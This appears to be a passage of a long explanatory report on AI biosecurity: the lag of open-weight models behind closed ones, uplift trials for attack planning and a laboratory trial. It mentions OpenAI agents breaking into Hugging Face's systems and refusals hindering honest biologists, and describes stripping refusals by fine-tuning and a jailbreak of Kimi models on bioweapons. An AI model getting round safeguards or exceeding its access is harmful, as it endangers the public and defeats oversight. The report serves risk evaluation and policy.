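When Claude refused to help with the chikungunya project, the researchers' software switched to another company's model. That company could also have refused, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need any company's permission. If the model is good enough for a terrorist's purpose, the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT can only have delayed the terrorist. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and what other people do in the meantime.

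### Why nobody can repair or recall a downloaded model

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them, and a modest amount of further training can undo the model's tendency to refuse. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans work only on the provider's own service, and the provider can't recall a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen.

Specialists disagree about how easy it is to remove the safeguards from the largest models. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology research at the policy institute RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" with the open models it tested. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that the attempt often damages a very large model. But only one skilled person has to succeed, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else. People have already published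 versions of many open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

### How long is the lag?

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, four months behind the leading closed models. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and measured how long it had been since the leading closed model was not significantly better.

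"Not significantly better" is a standard that favours open models. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. According to the post, though, private tests may exaggerate the gap if outside companies run the open models badly. Epoch AI adds that the leading companies keep some of their best models unreleased, but this matters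 less here because most terrorists can't use those models.

The most detailed public comparison for cyber attacks is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not the best at cyber even when it was new, so the institute's overall range of four to seven months slightly understates DeepSeek's lag.

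The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, and Alexander Barry assessed that model's successor for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
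| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

It is hard to tell whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. AISI's figure for cyber has fallen since it measured a lag of six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. Epoch AI's figure for general capabilities has risen slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. AISI also cautions that open models may take longer to match the recent large jumps in closed models' cyber abilities.

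### The lag in biology

AISI says its cyber results can't be extended to other fields. Nobody seems to have published an equally careful figure for biology, only partial comparisons, though SecureBio has much of the necessary data. Its public dashboard combines biology scores from nine companies' models over more than three years.

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. A version that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible scored about the same on average as the closed model o3 on four biology tests from SecureBio. OpenAI had released o3 in April, so open models were less than four months behind at that level. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a similar result from OpenAI's testing, in which gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of a leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge.

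Later evidence supports this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind the frontier on both cyber and biology. Guerra says the open models her team tested have biological abilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models.

Two open models even scored higher than a closed one in a small test by working scientists. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded answers to a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85 per cent at their highest effort settings, Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question marked by one person can't establish a ranking, and Kimi K3 also scored 75 per cent at a lower effort setting, but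 the test does show that honest biologists already have a reason to switch to open models.

These comparisons suggest that open-weight models lag closed ones by months rather than years. But most of them test whether a model can answer questions, and the best models now outscore human experts on many such tests. When several models score near the top, their scores can be similar even if some would help more with a long project.

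### Dating one biological threshold

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, meaning that it might be able to help a novice cause severe harm. If open models were four to eight months behind, one would have reached the same level roughly between November 2025 and March 2026.

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, a score of 147.3 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.0. ChatGPT agent came out between them, so it probably belongs near that range. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April 2026 with 151.6. On this measure, open models caught up six to nine months after ChatGPT agent came out.

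Each step is uncertain:

- The starting date reflects OpenAI's caution rather than proof, so an open model that matches ChatGPT agent may not be able to help a novice in this way.
- Epoch AI measured the four-month lag in 2026 and for general ability. It may have been different in 2025, or in biology.
- The two OpenAI models are only stand-ins for ChatGPT agent, which could also carry out tasks on the web. The margins of error are wide too. GPT-5's plausible range runs from 146 to 158, and Kimi K2.5's from 145 to 155.
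- A general score can be a poor guide to biology. The released version of gpt-oss scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, more than six points below o3, yet with extra training it matched o3 on SecureBio's tests.

These uncertainties affect the date more than the conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. ChatGPT agent was released in July 2025, so even a full year's lead would have ended in July 2026. By then CAISI had judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model five months newer than ChatGPT agent. Unless open models are unusually weak at biology, they have probably reached the level at which OpenAI first decided it needed its strongest biological safeguards.

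### What OpenAI checked before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals to make gpt-oss safe, because users could remove them, so it tried to find out how dangerous skilled users could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They removed the refusals and then trained gpt-oss further on biology, using specialist data that a novice would struggle to assemble.

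On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. This comparison was the more reassuring part of the result, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High". The altered model was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with existing open models. On most tests, at least one of those models did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. They concluded that the release would add little to the risk.

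OpenAI cut back the biology data used to train its open-weight model gpt-oss, but this seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced.

If every developer relies on comparing its new model with existing open ones, the danger can grow in small steps. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so each release looks acceptable, but after ten releases the public could have a model that nobody would have agreed to publish in one step. A developer can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with o3 and with its own "High" threshold.

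Few developers seem to test their open models thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes standards for this testing and reviews 37 model families released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all the standards, and most met none.

### Kimi and the other leading open models

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it set a record for open-weight models on cyber tasks but remained well behind the leading American models. It couldn't complete the hardest stages of attacking flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop attacks. GLM-5.2 also fell short on long attacks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security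 company Irregular, reports that the model often completed the early stages but never finished one.

The best-known recent case involving biological weapons is a jailbreak that the security company Mindgard found in July 2026. Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss biological weapons and assassinations, and the models then produced further ideas unprompted, according to a BBC report summarised in Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. The safeguards failed, but Mindgard did not establish whether any of the advice would work, so the finding can't show that the models gave a terrorist anything useful.

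Moonshot was slow to react. Mindgard notified the company on 27 July and sent more details about a week later, according to 24 Chasa's *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, a Bulgarian account of the BBC story. Mindgard published its report on 12 September. Moonshot asked for further information only after the BBC contacted it for comment. The company said that its models usually refuse such requests in its own tests and that it had begun an internal review.

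Moonshot can fix the service it runs, which would help against people who use Kimi through its website but not against someone who has downloaded the weights. CAISI, which measured GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks, points out that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. Jailbreak tests therefore matter much less for open models than for closed ones.

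### Do closed models help their rivals catch up?

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, may be one reason the lag is so short. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is still an allegation, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

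If Graphistry is right, selling access to a closed model helps produce the open model that makes its safeguards less useful. Developers of closed models can slow this by detecting customers who collect answers in bulk, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable. But a distiller's requests may look like ordinary questions about mathematics or programming, and skill at those subjects also helps with weapons work.

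Distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 falls so far behind on the hardest cyber attacks. Biological safeguards might also limit what a distiller can copy, because a classifier that blocks answers about dangerous viruses blocks them for rival companies as well as terrorists. A rival would have to get that knowledge from scientific papers and its own experts. This could be a benefit of safeguards on closed models, though nobody seems to have measured it.

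### Who can run the largest models?

The best open models are too big to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold the model. In practice, someone would probably rent three servers with eight chips each. Assuming each chip costs $3 an hour, the bill would be $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has just under $30,000, could afford about 17 days.

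Paying a company that already runs the model is much cheaper than running it oneself. The biologists who compared Kimi, DeepSeek and Claude spent $4.59 in total. AISI estimates that a long simulated cyber attack costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at its advertised price, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. But a hosting company can log requests and block customers, so renting brings back some of the risk of being caught. The risk depends on the host, and an attacker can look for one that keeps no records.

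A terrorist must therefore choose between a very capable model that somebody else may be watching, a private copy that takes money and skill to run, and a smaller model that runs on cheap equipment. The smaller models will improve. Developers can compress a large model into a small one through distillation, and CTC at West Point notes that a small specialised model often beats a large general one in its own subject. Toner estimates that abilities move from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip in a couple of years, which suggests roughly how long hardware will remain an obstacle.

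### What can anyone do with a few months?

The argument against the safeguards is that terrorists can use an open-weight model instead. Once a model good enough for their purposes is public, improving Claude's or ChatGPT's classifiers no longer keeps that level of ability from them. The people most worth stopping are patient and competent, so they are also the most likely to switch. On this view, the safeguards now do little to stop a serious attacker while their refusals hinder honest biologists, including vaccine researchers, and the money would be better spent on DNA screening or vaccines.

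This argument defeats the claim that safeguards can deny terrorists these capabilities, but not the case for delaying their access, which Toner makes with her idea of an adaptation buffer. AISI likewise describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when people defending computer networks can use the best closed models before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

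The value of that time depends on how quickly the defence can be built. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a closed model in January and in an open one six months later. If the defence is a software repair that takes five months, everyone can be protected before the open model arrives. If it is a new law on DNA screening that takes three years to pass and enforce, the delay reduces the exposure from three years to two and a half. A few months' delay therefore helps much more against cyber attacks than against biological ones, although companies have put their strongest safeguards on biology. Governments could get more from the delay if they started building the slow defences before the dangerous ability appeared.

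Even in cyber security, the time may be too short for some defenders. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Each new ability also restarts the delay. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons. If no earlier model had reached it, and the lag in biology is four to eight months, an open model will reach that level between January and May 2027. Until then, the safeguards on Mythos and its public version withhold something that terrorists can't download. Guerra thinks there is still much to protect. She told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

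But if closed models stop improving at biology, open models will catch up, and the safeguards will keep less and less from terrorists. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step forward in biological ability. One release can't establish a trend, and the tests may be too easy to show further progress.

Safeguards on closed models also work against people who never think of switching to an open one. The bombers and plotters in known cases often used ChatGPT, although open models were available. Guerra says safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow a sophisticated state programme. Many terrorist groups fall between the two, and whether safeguards stop them depends on whether they have a member who can run an open model well. Boko Haram may soon have such a member, since it has AI units and internal training.

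### Should companies stop publishing the weights?

Open-weight models have large benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and a laboratory can rely on a model that no provider will change or withdraw. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

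Papadatos calls that claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In cyber security the disagreement is finely balanced, because attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws. The case for openness is weaker for dangerous biology, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect millions of people that quickly.

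Most proposals to limit open models would leave ordinary ones alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree never to release the weights of models with an expert virologist's skills. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours "selective openness" over a choice between fully open and fully closed. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of biology tasks for AI agents, suggests that safeguards against designing sequences that evade DNA screening should apply to all users, while vetted researchers could still get help with tasks such as programming laboratory robots. A developer could do this by publishing a model without the most dangerous skills and keeping the full version on its own servers. That would require a reliable way to remove those skills, and Guerra says it is unclear whether anyone will ever make safeguards that withstand tampering.

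National rules would leave large gaps. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Even if it did, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek all come from Chinese companies, so an American limit would do little unless China adopted a similar one.

Chinese developers have shown some willingness to delay releasing weights. In August 2026, Z.ai said it would publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks late because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners would test the model in the meantime. Two weeks is enough to find some serious flaws and warn the makers of vulnerable software. But it adds little to the months by which open-weight models already trail closed ones, and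 once the weights are public, Z.ai cannot control who uses them.

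## Does a language model help people plan a biological or chemical attack?

Terrorists can get past some safeguards, and can avoid others by downloading an open-weight model, but this matters only if the model then helps them. Trials show that models do help on paper, but the trials were small, and most came from the company whose models they tested.

### How a planning trial works

A planning trial measures uplift without anyone handling a pathogen. The organisers randomly assign people to two groups so that the most able don't all end up in one. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use a language model. Everyone has the same time to write a plan for the same task. Experts then score the plans against a list of steps a workable plan must get right, ideally without knowing who had the model.

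Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the easiest alternative to access. GAO's test of bombing and power grid plots had no such comparison group. Anthropic also argues that a quiz can't show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice.

The uplift ratio is the AI group's average score divided by the internet group's. Suppose nine people with AI average 40 points out of 100 and nine without it average 20. The ratio is 2, but with so few people, luck could have moved either average. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores in a group divided by the square root of the number of people. If the standard deviations are 12 and 9 points, the standard errors are 4 and 3. An approximate 95 per cent range for the ratio runs from R ÷ k to R × k, where

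k = e^(1.96 × √((s₁/m₁)² + (s₂/m₂)²))

Here, *R* is the ratio, *m₁* and *m₂* are the two averages, and *s₁* and *s₂* are their standard errors. In the example, *k* is about 1.42, so the range runs from 1.4 to 2.8. A trial that seems to show a doubling could therefore reflect a modest improvement or nearly a tripling.

### The first trials found little

In a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 36 people of varying expertise planned biological attacks. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. People with one model did slightly worse than those with only the internet, and people with the other did slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant.

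OpenAI's January 2024 trial of GPT-4 involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These gains weren't statistically significant, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

Both results are now dated. RAND's participants used public versions of the models and struggled with refusals, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together. OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 that refused less, but GPT-4 was far weaker in biology than its successors. By 2025 the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting (cited in Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

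### Anthropic's trials since 2025

The two-day trial that led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards on Claude Opus 4 also tested a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic hired outside participants in groups of eight to ten, and Deloitte marked their plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only internet access scored 25 per cent on average, Sonnet 4's users 42 per cent and Opus 4's users 63 per cent. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the ratio of its users' average score to that of an internet-only group had been 1.53.

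Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. The company also set an upper limit of 5, at which it expected significant additional risk. It reports a margin of 13 points for each of the two scores used to calculate the ratio. If that margin is the standard deviation among nine people, the ratio could be from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a 95 per cent margin for the average, the range is 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8, so the trial couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold, and Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass.

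The upper limit was impossible to reach because the internet group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the gap between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible gap was 0.75.

Anthropic runs this expensive kind of trial only on weaker models that may not need the stronger safeguards, and it has used other tasks for its best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a virology trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote laboratory protocols. The counts of critical mistakes in the three virology trials below come from *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (an early version of Mythos).

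| Claude model | Task | Uplift ratio | Critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Acquisition plan | 1.70 | Made by every participant |
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Acquisition plan | 2.53 | Made by every participant |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Virology protocol | 1.97 | 5.6 on average |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Virology protocol | – | 6.6 on average |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Virology protocol | 1.7 | 4.3 on average |
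| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Catastrophic attack | – | Gaps in every plan |

The table doesn't show a steady trend. Opus 4.6's users made more critical mistakes than Opus 4.5's, perhaps because results from small groups vary a lot. Mythos Preview's users made the fewest, yet its ratio was lower than Opus 4.5's. A ratio can fall because the internet group did better, so ratios from separate trials are a poor guide to progress. Nobody using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol. In a separate exercise on catastrophic attacks, the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

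### The June 2026 statement on well-resourced groups

For the Mythos 5 trial, Anthropic formed five teams of three. Each had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models, so the teams resembled a well-funded terrorist cell more than a lone novice. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of planning, and the least in acquiring and producing the weapon. Stress-testing revealed critical gaps in every plan. The uplift ratings reflect how much help the teams felt they had received, and Anthropic reports no internet-only score for comparison.

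In a chemical weapons trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The participants mostly rated the uplift as moderate. Anthropic says the model gave significant uplift compared with the internet group, but three people are too few for a reliable comparison. The attacks were plausible on paper but faced problems of physics and scale that the model couldn't solve. The record of testing is also shorter for chemistry than for biology, because Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own for Claude Opus 4.

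Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It still judged the model to be just below CB-2, its threshold for models that can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. It thought Mythos 5 was too weak at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes.

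The strongest evidence for a higher rating came from a peaceful exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that similar work would take 72.5 working days on average without AI. If they were right, the teams worked about 36 times as fast as usual. But no team worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate, and the exercise shows that generalists can match specialists when both have AI.

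Anthropic also treated Mythos 5, like many of its earlier models, as having reached CB-1, the level for help with known weapons. Open-weight models may therefore reach that level sooner than an estimate starting from Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, suggests. In the same month as the Mythos 5 trial, Anthropic said its cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

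### What OpenAI and Google have published

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently doesn't count OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, perhaps because the model was no longer current.

OpenAI publishes tests of its models working alone. On a test about laboratory protocols, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8 per cent and human experts scored 54 per cent. Such tests measure the model's performance, but not how much a person would gain from using it.

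Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google described its tests of Gemini 3 Pro only briefly and withheld many of the results. He criticizes Anthropic more mildly for the same thing. Anthropic has said that some thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares its complete assessment with its outside testers. This is a fair reason for secrecy, since an attacker could learn from detailed results where a model is most useful, but it leaves everyone else relying on the company's summary.

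### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI or SecureBio, ran a broader study without relying on the models' developers. They tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of tasks. Ten participants, including graduates in English and film, answered questions about subjects such as virology, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. They had between 1.5 and 13 hours, depending on the task. Those with AI could use models from several companies, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4.

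Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). This figure compares odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. That is a large gain, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong. The table shows average scores, in per cent, on three of the tests.

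| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Long virology task | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the first two tests in the table. With equal time, the experts might have outscored the novices.

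AI made no clear difference on the long virology task, which participants had up to 13 hours to complete. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on, so nobody needed help finding it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. The result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help with long projects, but it is also a reason not to assume that the gains on short questions carry over to them.

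The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. People who learn to use the models better, or who trust them more, could therefore gain more than these participants did. But novices can't easily tell when to trust a model. Participants with AI scored only about 45 per cent on answers they said they were completely certain of.

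### What the participants said about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

The figure can't support such a broad conclusion. It comes mostly from participants' written comments about their work, and the suggested topics for those comments didn't include refusals. Someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might not have mentioned it. The tasks were also dual-use questions, and a provider would want its model to answer many of them for a student. Only 11 per cent of participants used Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic protected with its stronger safeguards, so the study provides little evidence of how well modern classifiers work. It does show that ordinary refusals in mid-2025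 rarely stopped people from getting help with sensitive biology.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible wrong answer can deter an attacker better than a refusal, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A novice would probably waste time on a false answer. But classifiers make most of their mistakes on harmless users, so a provider that gave false answers would also mislead students and vaccine researchers, perhaps dangerously. If they were refused, they would at least know that they needed another source.

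### What would a terrorist gain?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether tests like these show if a model could help an amateur develop a biological weapon. Anthropic admits that it is hard to infer from test scores how much a model would help a real attacker. It doesn't know how skilled attackers are, its tests use substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about how much practical skill matters.

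Participants in Anthropic's test had access to models without safeguards. This is the right way to judge the value of safeguards because it measures the help they are supposed to block. The results probably overstate what an attacker could get from an ordinary account, but they are a better guide to what the same attacker could get from an equally capable open-weight model with its refusals removed.

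The participants also differed from terrorists in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Most of the people doing the written tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers, whereas a terrorist may work obsessively for months. But some participants had experience testing language models and writing prompts, which many terrorists would lack.

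A higher score matters only if it brings the attacker closer to a plan that works. Suppose one model produces a plan with seven critical mistakes, and a better model produces one with four. A novice with an even chance of correcting each mistake would correct them all less than 1 per cent of the time with the first model and 6 per cent with the second. An expert who corrects nine mistakes in ten would go from 48 per cent to 66 per cent. The better model helps both, but only the expert is likely to end up with a sound plan.

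Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more expertise, and that its protocols remained superficial until an expert refined them. In the chemical tests, it presented invented figures as confidently as those it had looked up. A group with a trained biologist or chemist therefore has more to gain than a lone novice, although Anthropic's first trials and much of the public debate focused on novices.

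Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give a provider time to notice the user or fix a jailbreak. It concedes that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. In a two-day trial, participants using Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on their plans. If a plan of that quality were enough, banning the user a week later would be too late. But every participant made critical mistakes, so most novices would have to come back for more help.

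Developers also have an interest in the results of their own trials. A company can release a model with fewer restrictions if it scores low, while a high score advertises the model's ability and helps justify reserving it for vetted customers. Anthropic had Deloitte do the marking, which helps, but Anthropic still chose the task and the thresholds. Results can depend heavily on who does the marking. The experts who tested Mythos 5 rated the attack scenarios they had produced with it as largely feasible, whereas stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan from the separate team trial.

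In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model with its stronger safeguards, but warned that the company's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. The harder decision came before Opus 5, with Mythos 5 in June, when Anthropic admitted that its judgement on CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Opus 5, released in July, as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

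Even an independent grader could only judge whether a plan looks right. Anthropic couldn't check by experiment whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. Specialists generally agree that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing, but according to Anthropic, some think its importance is overstated. Grading written plans can't settle that disagreement, because nobody has to carry the plans out.

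## Does the help carry over from paper to the laboratory?

Little of the help carried over to the laboratory for novices using the models of mid-2025. In the largest laboratory trial so far, about one novice in 17 completed the main series of tasks, and people with a language model did no better than people with only the internet. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models released in 2026 or with trained biologists.

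### Why tacit knowledge matters

In a biology laboratory, tacit knowledge includes handling samples without contaminating them and seeing at a glance whether cells are healthy. These skills are hard to put into words, and people usually learn them from a colleague who watches them work and corrects their mistakes. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on laboratory trials, points out that a novice can fail even with a correct protocol, because they may not know which setting to use or what to do when the expected result doesn't appear.

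If an attacker without these skills would fail even with a perfect protocol, withholding the protocol prevents little. But a language model can also answer questions while someone works and look at a photograph of a failed experiment. If that help can replace an experienced colleague, the safeguards are withholding something very valuable to an attacker.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the researchers work for Active Site, a non-profit that measures how AI affects biological skills. From June to August 2025, 153 people could attend 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half of the participants came from biological subjects.

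The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. Software blocked email and messaging so that nobody in either group could ask an outsider for help.

The five tasks used low-risk materials and resembled parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task, but they had to find a method themselves and choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

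Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose as their main measure the number of people who would complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The table shows the results for each task, in per cent, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial.

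| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82 | 78 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69 | 55 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells. If AI made no difference to that task, a gap this large in its favour would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 62.5 per cent of the group without AI. That wider gap would appear by chance only 2.5 per cent of the time, but Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for having tested several tasks, so one result like this is modest evidence. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

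People with AI tended to get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and a group that gets ahead early in a task will usually still be ahead at the later steps.

AI companies helped pay for the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a finding of little uplift suits them. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, an independent statistician assigned people to the groups, and the judging was blind, so the funders had little chance to influence the result.

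### How much help could the trial have missed?

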